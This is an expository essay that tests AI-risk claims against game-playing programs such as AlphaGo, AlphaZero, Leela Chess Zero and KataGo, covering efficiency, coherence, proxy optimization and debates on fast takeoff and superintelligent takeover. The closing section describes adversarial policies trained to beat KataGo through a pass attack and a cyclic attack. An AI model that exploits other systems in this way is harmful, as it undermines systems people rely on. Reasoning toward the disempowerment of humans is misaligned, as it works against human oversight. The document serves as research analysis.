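# Game-Playing AI and Other Narrow Superhuman Systems as Evidence about Superhuman Optimizers

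## The claims to be tested and how game-playing programs work

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games such as chess, Go and poker. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs have since surpassed the best humans at Go and several forms of poker, and they can compete with strong players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Programs that reliably beat the best humans are superhuman optimizers, which are systems that reach a given objective more reliably than the best humans can. They are also narrow, meaning that their inputs, actions and training are limited to one task or a small family of tasks.

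Writers on AI risk have long made general claims about how very strong optimizers will behave. Many of these claims come from agent foundations, theoretical research on idealized agents associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of the clearest statements are on Arbital, a reference site from the 2010s. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI. Four claims recur: that strong optimizers will find strategies people cannot foresee, that they will make no error a person can predict, that they will act as if maximizing one consistent objective, and that they will exploit any gap between the measured goal and the intended one. A chess engine is a very strong optimizer, though not a superintelligence, and people can inspect its moves one at a time.

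### Why games came first

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon thought chess an ideal problem to start with, partly because its allowed moves and ultimate goal are sharply defined. These two features also make chess useful for testing claims about optimizers. Because the rules are exact, researchers can set up any position, run a program on it a thousand times, and change one piece to see how the program's play changes. They also don't have to argue about what the program was supposed to do, since the goal is clear.

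In a few cases, researchers know the result of perfect play. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts the number of legal positions in checkers at about 10^18, few enough for researchers to have proved by computer that perfect play ends in a draw. Chess, with roughly 10^47 positions, and Go, with 10^170, are far too large for such a proof. But chess endgame tablebases list the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer and in some with seven, so anyone can check an engine's moves in those positions for errors.

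Chess and Go are two-player games of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole position, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In poker, some cards are hidden, while Diplomacy has simultaneous moves and rewards cooperation. Games like poker and Diplomacy are closer to ordinary decisions, but the "best move" is harder to define in them.

Games also put a number on superiority. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

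1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400)),

counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 200-point lead gives 0.76. For a player 800 points behind, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. Over a hundred games that means one win, or two draws.

Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a Go program's 5,000 cannot be compared with a chess grandmaster's 2,700. They also reduce strength to a single number, based on results against the opponents a program has met. A program with a high rating might still lose to a weaker player who uses a special method.

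### Strategies people cannot foresee

Anyone watching a much stronger chess player is more certain of the result than of the next move. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A spectator can use the Elo formula to predict that the favorite will take 99% of the points and still guess most of the moves wrong. In discussions of AI risk, the worry is an "unforeseen maximum", where a system finds an action nobody had considered that leads to the outcome it is optimizing for.

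Surprise by itself proves little, since a beginner's moves surprise grandmasters too. Evidence for the claim has to show that strong players overlooked or rejected a move that later proved good. Evidence against it would show that experts could list a program's plans in advance and that the program won by carrying out familiar plans with fewer mistakes. In a middle case, nobody foresees the move, but good players understand it within minutes of seeing it. That would support a weaker claim with different practical consequences, because people could review a plan they could never have invented.

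The Arbital page goes further, claiming that a weak program might recognizably favor pawn moves or the center of the board, but that past the human level no such description should ever override "it makes the moves that will win". A reader's comment under the page imagines two superhuman engines, one playing in the daring style of Mikhail Tal and the other in the cautious style of Tigran Petrosian, which an expert could tell apart without being able to beat either. This probably wouldn't be a counterexample on its own, because several moves are often equally good and a program can habitually choose one sort. The habit becomes a problem for the theory once it makes the program lose games and people can predict it.

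### Efficiency

The second claim concerns that possibility. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The first part of this property, epistemic efficiency, means that you cannot predict a directional bias in the agent's estimates. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the figure. The second part, instrumental efficiency, means that the agent's strategy achieves at least as much expected utility, under its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

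The page's main analogy is the stock market. Share prices of large companies are sometimes badly wrong, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% correction over the coming month. Corporations are a contrasting example, since their share prices often jump when they fire a chief executive whom many investors had regarded as a mistake for years.

Arbital counts a modern chess program as efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will not find a better move by studying the board. It does not count the program as efficient relative to all of humanity, because a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move, and nobody would dismiss the suggestion out of hand.

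A rule written down before the game would refute efficiency if it showed a person where the program will go wrong and how to exploit the mistake. A single blunder or a known rate of blunders would not be enough. The definition is less clear about a person who discovers the rule with a computer's help and then applies it unaided, because it refers to what you can predict or think of and does not mention tools.

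A critic in the discussion under the page doubts that any argument about AI risk needs a property as strong as efficiency, since the safety problem looks much the same for a system that is smarter than people in some ways but not in others. A respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but adds that an AI inefficient in every domain could not even play superhuman chess. This assumes that superhuman play implies efficiency, and a program that beats every champion but still has a predictable weakness would be a counterexample.

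### Coherence

An agent is coherent if an observer can describe its choices and valuations as maximizing a single expected utility. Each possible outcome is assigned a number, its utility, and a gamble's expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. A coherent agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example of what can happen otherwise. A candidate for a university job is choosing among three contracts:

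| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in prestige costs only a little pay. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because C pays much more. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

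A candidate who knows the dean's plan can stop partway, and Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks this simple version. He fixes it by moving the payment to the start. The dean now offers A for $20 as a final deal. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, also as a final deal. If the candidate refuses that too, the choice is between C and A, both free. Reasoning backward, the candidate would take C at the last step. Refusing B therefore means getting C, so the candidate would accept B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means getting B, so the candidate pays as long as A minus $20 is still better than B. Foresight has led the candidate to pay $20 for A, which was available for free at the last step.

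Coherence in this sense is a property of outward behavior. As Yudkowsky stresses in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a coherent agent need not store a utility number anywhere or value any particular thing. People disagree about how much follows for real AI systems. *There are no coherence theorems*, for example, argues that money-pump conclusions depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

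Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the version of the claim that games can test. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so the article predicts only that humans will be unable to specify any large violation in advance, because a violation simple enough for people to predict is also simple enough for the agent to remove. Chess suits this test well because its only outcomes are win, draw and loss. This rules out a problem Gustafsson warns about, that one can excuse any sequence of choices by describing the outcomes finely enough, for instance by treating "A, when I could have had it free" as a separate outcome. An engine fails the test if a person can say beforehand that it will assign very different values to two positions that the rules guarantee are equal in value.

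Such a failure might not do much damage to the general claim, because Arbital allows for inconsistencies that don't harm the agent. It also makes an exception for systems that get their power from running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and can't modify themselves, and chess engines look a lot like such systems.

### Proxies

A proxy is the measured quantity that a system is trained or told to maximize, as distinct from what its designers want. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* holds that a powerful agent maximizing a proxy U will in effect seek out the places where U is higher than the true value V. Selecting for high scores is enough to cause this, without any ill will. Suppose that five options are each worth $10, with estimates of their value typically off by $2, and five others are each worth minus $20, with estimates typically off by $100. All ten estimates are correct on average,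 but the highest will belong to one of the bad options about nine times in ten.

Searching more options turns up larger errors, so according to the page, the problem should worsen as AI becomes more powerful. The page also says that nobody had yet stated convincing conditions for when the curse applies. If a proxy and the true value are simply correlated, as in a two-variable bell curve, choosing the option with the highest proxy value can be the best available way to get a high true value.

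*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy does harm. In its example, happiness x and beauty y both matter, true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, which is then also the total. This is a serious loss if the starting point was x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but a small improvement if it was x = y = 2, with a total of 4. Evidence that a system exploited a gap between its proxy and true value therefore does not by itself show that it left people worse off than before.

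Evidence would support the fourth claim if it showed systems scoring higher on the measure while doing worse by their designers' own standards, and this becoming more common as the systems grew stronger. Stronger systems that improved on both counts would be evidence against it. Ordinary chess and Go hardly test the claim, because the rules define winning and a program can train on wins directly. The measure and the designers' goal can diverge when designers use a score as a substitute for what they want, as in many video games, or when a program can act on something besides the board.

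### How an AlphaZero-type program works

Traditional chess engines combine a search through possible sequences of moves with an evaluation formula that human experts design and tune. DeepMind replaced the formula with a neural network that learns from scratch. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced the method in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

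The network takes a board position as input and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, that indicate which moves look promising. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move. As Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate policy network for the moves and a value network for the estimate. The newer programs combine the two in one network, but the old names are still used for its two functions.

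Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a tree search. For every move in the tree it stores the network's initial probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions found beyond that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and goes down the tree, always taking the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). The bonus shrinks with each visit, so a move with a probability of 0.6 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.6 but has one proportional to 0.1 after five visits. An untried move with a probability of 0.2 then has the larger bonus. The search therefore visits promising moves most often but keeps returning to neglected ones. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path.

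During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations per move, then chose a move with probability proportional to its visit count. Random noise in the search encouraged exploration. In competition, it played the most visited move.

Training data come from self-play. The network begins with random settings, and the program plays both sides of each game, searching before every move. For each position it records the search's distribution of visits, π, and, once the game is over, the result z: +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the loss

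(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes value estimates that differ from the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves, penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produced. The third keeps the network's settings from growing too large. The updated network then guides the next round of games.

The loop works because searching usually finds better moves than the network would pick without it. Training the network to imitate the search improves its first guesses, which makes the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the games. It started with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules and a few technical settings.

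Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search. Silver and colleagues rated it at 5,185 Elo with search and five seconds per move. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the weaker version should score about one point in every 200,000 games against the stronger one. Calling such a program superhuman therefore means little without saying how many search visits it had for each move.

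Two features of the design could cause weaknesses. The loss compares each estimate with the result of a game but never compares the estimates for two related positions, so any consistency between them is a by-product of training. And because the training positions come from self-play, the program gets little training on types of positions it rarely reaches when playing against copies of itself.

The program also has a small proxy problem. Because v is only an estimate of the true result, a search that picks the highest estimate will tend to select positions that v overrates. Silver and colleagues make a similar point in comparing AlphaZero with traditional engines. The traditional method passes the largest errors up to the final decision, whereas AlphaZero averages over many positions, which tends to cancel errors out. This may help explain how AlphaZero could compete with Stockfish, a leading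 traditional engine, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

The narrowness reply is that programs like these provide little or no evidence about general superintelligence, because a chess program works out consequences only on the board, while a general intelligence could follow them from one domain into another. In Arbital's example, a person wins a chess tournament, rents a car with the prize money and drives to the supermarket for milk. If this is right, testing the four claims in a game mainly shows whether they are true of that game.

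## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: play beyond human knowledge

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won all but the fourth.

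According to Silver and colleagues, the policy network in this version of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, so anything new in its play built on what people already knew.

### Move 37

The best-known move of the match came in game 2. Go players learn early that a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, says players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where a colleague who knew Go well was explaining the games. The colleague paused, then said he wouldn't expect to see this in a human game. People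 in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

These are the memories of people who helped build the program, but Go players' later behavior supports them. Silver says players now regard the move as reasonable, and Lanctot cites a 2023 paper that found ideas from AI have improved human play. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a strong optimizer can find strategies that experts do not foresee. It is weaker evidence that such strategies are beyond human understanding, since players eventually understood this one, though it took them more than a few minutes.

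### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, used no human games. Its first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 of Google's specialized chips while the older version used 48. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

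AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much that Go players already knew, including standard corner sequences, called joseki, that people had refined over centuries. It eventually played previously unknown variations more often, and top players now study them. It sometimes learned things in an odd order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

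Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. So beyond some point, playing better Go was not the same as playing more like a human expert. This is stronger evidence for unforeseen strategies than one famous move, because it covers many positions that nobody selected for being surprising.

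AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games, with a separate network for each. It overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours of training, the champion program Elmo in shogi after less than two, and the AlphaGo version that beat Lee after eight. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games at one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
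| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero lost no games in the chess match, but it scored only 64% with draws counted as half. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, although frequent draws between strong programs tend to compress chess ratings. During self-play, AlphaZero also used familiar openings, frequently playing each of the 12 most popular among humans.

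Still, some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge seems to be new. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found that AlphaZero's games encode features absent from human games. They extracted candidate concepts from the network, chose positions that illustrated them, and worked with four top grandmasters to see whether people could grasp and apply the ideas. People could review a strategy that such players can learn from examples, even if they would never have invented it.

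### Yudkowsky's reading of the match

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) used the match to illustrate several ideas from agent foundations. He wrote the essay after game 2, posted it during game 3, and added notes after AlphaGo lost game 4. In the first games, professional commentators thought the positions were even or that Lee was ahead, and then AlphaGo won. Yudkowsky suspected that AlphaGo had been pulling ahead all along. The program maximized its probability of winning, so it would prefer a 95% chance of winning by half a point to a 90% chance of winning by twenty. Spectators who judged the game by visible territory would miss its advantage.

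He connected this to "edge instantiation", the idea that a highly optimized solution tends to lie at an extreme of the space of possibilities and lack features people consider typical of a solution. In this case the missing feature was a visible lead. It was also an unforeseen maximum, because people had expected a very strong player to build territory early, but territory was never part of the goal.

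A program that maximizes its probability of winning gains nothing from winning by more, but it is less certain that this explains why the first three games looked close. After game 4, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the apparent closeness might be a quirk of AlphaGo's search algorithm. One published self-play game from late in AlphaGo Zero's first run ended in a half-point win, but this doesn't resolve the question, because close results are expected when a program plays itself. In any case, the designers wanted AlphaGo to win, so dropping the visible lead did no harm. The match shows that an optimizer can discard something people expected to see, but it isn't an example of one discarding something they valued.

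AlphaGo gave weaker evidence of instrumental efficiency. When commentators called several of its moves mistakes, Yudkowsky argued that if you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that you misjudged X or Y. AlphaGo then lost game 4 after playing strange-looking moves that were in fact bad. Yudkowsky wrote that his essay was now "at least partially invalidated" and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that its odd-looking moves were mostly too clever for people to understand but sometimes just wrong.

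AlphaGo's loss in game 4 undermines the advice to dismiss apparent mistakes, because an observer who followed it would have trusted the program while it was losing. The loss does not refute efficiency as Arbital defines it, since nobody had said beforehand where AlphaGo would go wrong. The 2016 program's 100–0 loss to AlphaGo Zero shows that it was also far from perfect play, but does not show whether a human could have found its errors.

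Yudkowsky used the term "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat. He had expected AI to pass through this range quickly, but conceded that it might be wider than he had thought. He said the efficiency argument still held for chess, where he believed machine play had no such exploitable flaws. The window proved to be wide in Go, where amateurs later learned to beat a program much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo.

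The essay's other main concept is cognitive uncontainability. In its ordinary form, a system's best option lies outside the set of options you considered. In the strong form, you would not recognize the option as good even after seeing it, because you lack the knowledge to work out its consequences. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century reader looking at an air conditioner's design. Without knowing how pressure relates to heat, the reader would see no reason for it to cool a house.

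Move 37 clearly fits the ordinary form, but it fit the strong form only for an hour or two, while even people who had worked on AlphaGo could not say what the move was for. Its benefits became visible as the game continued. Go makes such moves unusually easy to understand afterward, because everyone knows its rules, a game takes a few hours, and players can replay a position as often as they like. The essay argues that superhuman strategies in a domain with poorly understood rules, such as persuading a human guard, would look much more like magic. This may be true, but we can't test it with the Go match.

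### Did AlphaGo Zero support fast local progress?

The 2016 essay also presented AlphaGo as evidence for Yudkowsky's side of an older debate. Since 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it outstripped the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky called "foom". He thought a few insights about designing a mind could produce such a jump. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialized tools, which different companies would build and trade.

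In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky wrote that DeepMind had thrown away all human knowledge of Go and its program got better. The new design was simpler and needed no components from other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far too strong for any human, without an AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky had not predicted this, and wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

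Hanson replied that the debate had always been about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy, not about progress in one narrow domain. Computer science already had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that outperform people at particular jobs, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience, most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and most of the difficulty is in managing that complexity. Finding another good tool is therefore weak evidence that a handful of tools will eventually be enough for everything.

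Some readers thought Hanson gave the result too little weight. Earlier game programs had been complicated combinations of the sort he described, and AlphaGo Zero had replaced one of them with something simpler and stronger. AlphaZero strengthened this objection two months later. Plaat credits it as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong in chess, shogi and Go, which had each needed specialized programs until then. But all three games have exact rules and a clear winner, and can be simulated with little computation. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. His answer addresses the speed of learning, but not whether the method would work where a program can't freely generate its own experience. Many of the later AI systems that attracted the most attention learned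 from enormous amounts of human writing instead.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects progress to be more gradual, disagreed with Yudkowsky on different grounds. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with Christiano's views. Christiano disagreed, saying that Go programs had improved by roughly one stone (the difference between neighboring amateur ranks) a year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was about where four more years of that trend and some extra hardware would have put it. The later versions were well ahead of the trend, by about ten years at his best guess. He found this impressive, but said that Go had attracted little investment before DeepMind arrived, so large improvements were easy to make. He expected fewer such jumps in an industry where many firms were already spending heavily.

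Yudkowsky worried that measuring progress in stones was a way to make a surprise look smooth after the fact. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014. He also asked Yudkowsky to name a future event that they would predict differently, rather than keep counting AlphaGo as a success.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. A small group with a good idea and plenty of computing power jumped about a decade ahead in a neglected field, which shows that such jumps are possible. A similar jump would count seriously against Christiano only if it happened in a crowded and economically important field, and against Hanson only if it happened across many fields at once.

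### Is the program a maximizer?

Yudkowsky compared a strong chess engine to a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will lead to a win. The engine isn't that powerful, but he argued that a person trying to predict its next move can do no better than to treat it as if it were. In his view, descriptions of a program's habits, such as frequent queen moves, stop being useful once the program is this strong.

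The search in an AlphaZero-type program works much like this description, since it follows moves to their consequences and compares the results. But the policy network that guides the search learns to predict which moves the search will visit often, which isn't quite the same as estimating each move's chance of winning.

Those habits are strong by themselves. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated only 89 points below the full program that beat Fan Hui, so by the Elo formula it should score about 37% against that program. Search adds much more strength, but the program's superhuman play can't be cleanly divided between habit and calculating consequences. The network learned by imitating searches, so it may store the results of past calculations, and it may also have learned to do some calculating internally.

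In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such internal calculation in Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero. They used only its policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass and has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could test one square at a time.

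For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both versions and copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the correct move, that square had held information the network needed. The square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Copying over its numbers in one of the later layers typically had an effect equivalent to reducing the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. On average, the most influential of the unrelated squares had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A simple statistical model could also predict that future move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the landing square in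 a network with random settings.

So the network looks ahead in at least some positions. Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they did not test whether the network compares alternative lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that it does. When there were two winning lines and Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one, the network often switched to the other. Cruz also traced the look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal there was faint. These results depended heavily on the type of position.

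A network can look ahead correctly and still not act on the result, however. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's policy network favored after each of its 15 layers. They studied 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final layers replaced it. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, and in 97% of cases the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

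This is a clear failure to maximize. The network had computed the better move and played a safer one, apparently because caution is a good rule in most of the positions it trained on. One can say that the bare network is too reluctant to sacrifice, which is the kind of psychological description Yudkowsky had declared obsolete. But he was talking about superhuman programs, and the bare network is not one. Given enough search, the full engine finds the forgotten solutions, although it needs more search than it would if it took its first guesses from the second-to-last layer. The time-machine picture therefore becomes more accurate as search increases, at least on puzzles of this kind. It describes how the whole program behaves with plenty of computing time, and it can be quite wrong about the program's parts.

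*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) showed that simple linear models could recover many human chess concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from AlphaZero's internal activity. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it had not copied these concepts from people. The concepts matched the network's activity only partly, and the method shows only that they correlate with that activity, not that the network uses them to choose moves. Still, strong play doesn't seem to require representing the board in a way completely foreign to humans.

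### Resources and sacrifices

Writers on AI risk often argue that strong agents will try to acquire resources whatever their final goal, because resources are useful for almost anything. The closest thing to a resource in chess is material, meaning the pieces a player still has. Tomašev and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated how much each piece is worth by predicting the results of AlphaZero's self-play games from the difference in the number of pieces. They did the same for versions of chess with altered rules. Here are the values in pawns for ordinary chess and for a variant in which pawns can also move backward:

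| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pawns can move backward | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |

The first row is close to the values in chess manuals. AlphaZero got no reward for capturing pieces, so material matters in its games only because it helps to win them. The second row supports this reading, since every other piece is worth less relative to pawns once pawns become more mobile. The numbers are limited because AlphaZero had only one second per move in these games, and because a correlation between material and winning doesn't show how the program itself weighs a pawn against an attack.

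McGrath and colleagues found that early in AlphaZero's training, material was the main predictor of its evaluations, while king safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaGo Zero developed similarly in Go. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. AlphaZero's games against Stockfish are famous for its sacrifices of material for long-term activity. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training-time search on the forgotten puzzles, most of which call for a sacrifice, an average of 93% of the search's visits went to the correct move.

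In these games, simple greed for resources is a mark of weak play. Strong programs collect resources when that helps them win and spend them when spending helps more. This agrees with the theoretical argument that resources are a means, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because an observer can explain both taking a pawn and giving one away as doing what wins.

The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky's argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The essay responds to people who think that a superintelligence with the whole solar system at its disposal would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky compares such a system to the chess engine Stockfish, which fights for every pawn unless it is setting a trap. He says that no equally simple version of Stockfish would still win at chess but let you have a pawn or two.

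Critics of the analogy between Stockfish and a superintelligence pointed out that you can easily take a few pawns from Stockfish if you are willing to ruin your position, because its goal is only partly opposed to yours. Defenders of the analogy replied that this is like selling dollar bills for 90 cents, which attracts buyers only because the seller loses money. You get your pawns, but then you lose the game and can't pursue any other goal on that board. If the loss stands for human extinction, a few pawns don't make up for it. One critic found this circular because it assumes that losing to a superintelligence would be final, whereas a person who loses to Stockfish can start another game or use the program to analyze old ones.

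Another reply was that a programmer could make Stockfish generous with a simple rule that gives away a pawn whenever the program is ahead by more than 20 points and would still be ahead by 15 afterward. The program would remain practically unbeatable. Yudkowsky's defenders accepted this but said it proved his point, because the generous version needs an extra rule. They added that the rule would last only because Stockfish can't rewrite itself.

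AlphaGo complicates that defense. Yudkowsky himself explained in 2016 that it gave up visible territory without any special rule, because extra points add nothing to its probability of winning once a win is secure. The 2016 version of Stockfish, by contrast, used an evaluation formula that awarded points directly for material, so some of its tenacity was built in. (Later versions use a neural network for evaluation.) The important difference is whether a goal can be fully achieved. Winning a game can be, but if the goal is to produce as much of something as possible, a little more energy always helps. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence trained by current methods would have many goals, at least one of them open-ended in this way. Programs that play only to win cannot show whether he is right, because their designers gave them a goal that can be fully achieved.

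## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that amateurs can learn to beat

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. It learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and volunteers supply the computing power for its continuing training. Professionals use it to analyze their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes training a program that has the skill of a novice but beats KataGo almost every time.

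"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that the KataGo network it tested plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human beyond about 128 visits per move. Many of the tests gave the network 4,096 visits per move.

### Training an opponent for one victim

An adversarial policy is a player trained only to beat one particular opponent, the victim. Wang and colleagues trained theirs against a copy of KataGo whose network never changed, instead of through self-play. The adversary learned only from its own side of each game, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

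The tree search also had to change, because the adversary was playing a different program. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The adversary's search used KataGo's network instead.

The adversary's network started with random weights, so it would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned very little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a later version each time it was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

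During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its only advantage was being able to run KataGo's network on any position, though it couldn't see the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can run the network this way.

### The pass attack

In Go, a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession. People usually leave hopeless stones where they are and agree at the end which ones to remove. KataGo was playing under computer rules that don't include this agreement, so a player generally has to capture the opponent's hopeless stones before passing.

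The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. A human player would call the scattered stones dead. KataGo passed while they were still on the board, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's area didn't count as territory, and the adversary won with its corner. KataGo made this mistake in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it lost by 86.

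KataGo lost to this attack under the rules it had trained on. Some people suspected that it was only following human scoring customs, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. The attack is still weak evidence about superhuman play, because it worked only when KataGo had almost no search and failed completely at 32 visits. KataGo also won all 1,000 test games once it was given a hand-written rule against passing too early.

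### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the version of KataGo with the passing rule. This adversary learned a quite different method. It places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls, where they have too little room to survive. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which turns a hopeless position into a winning one.

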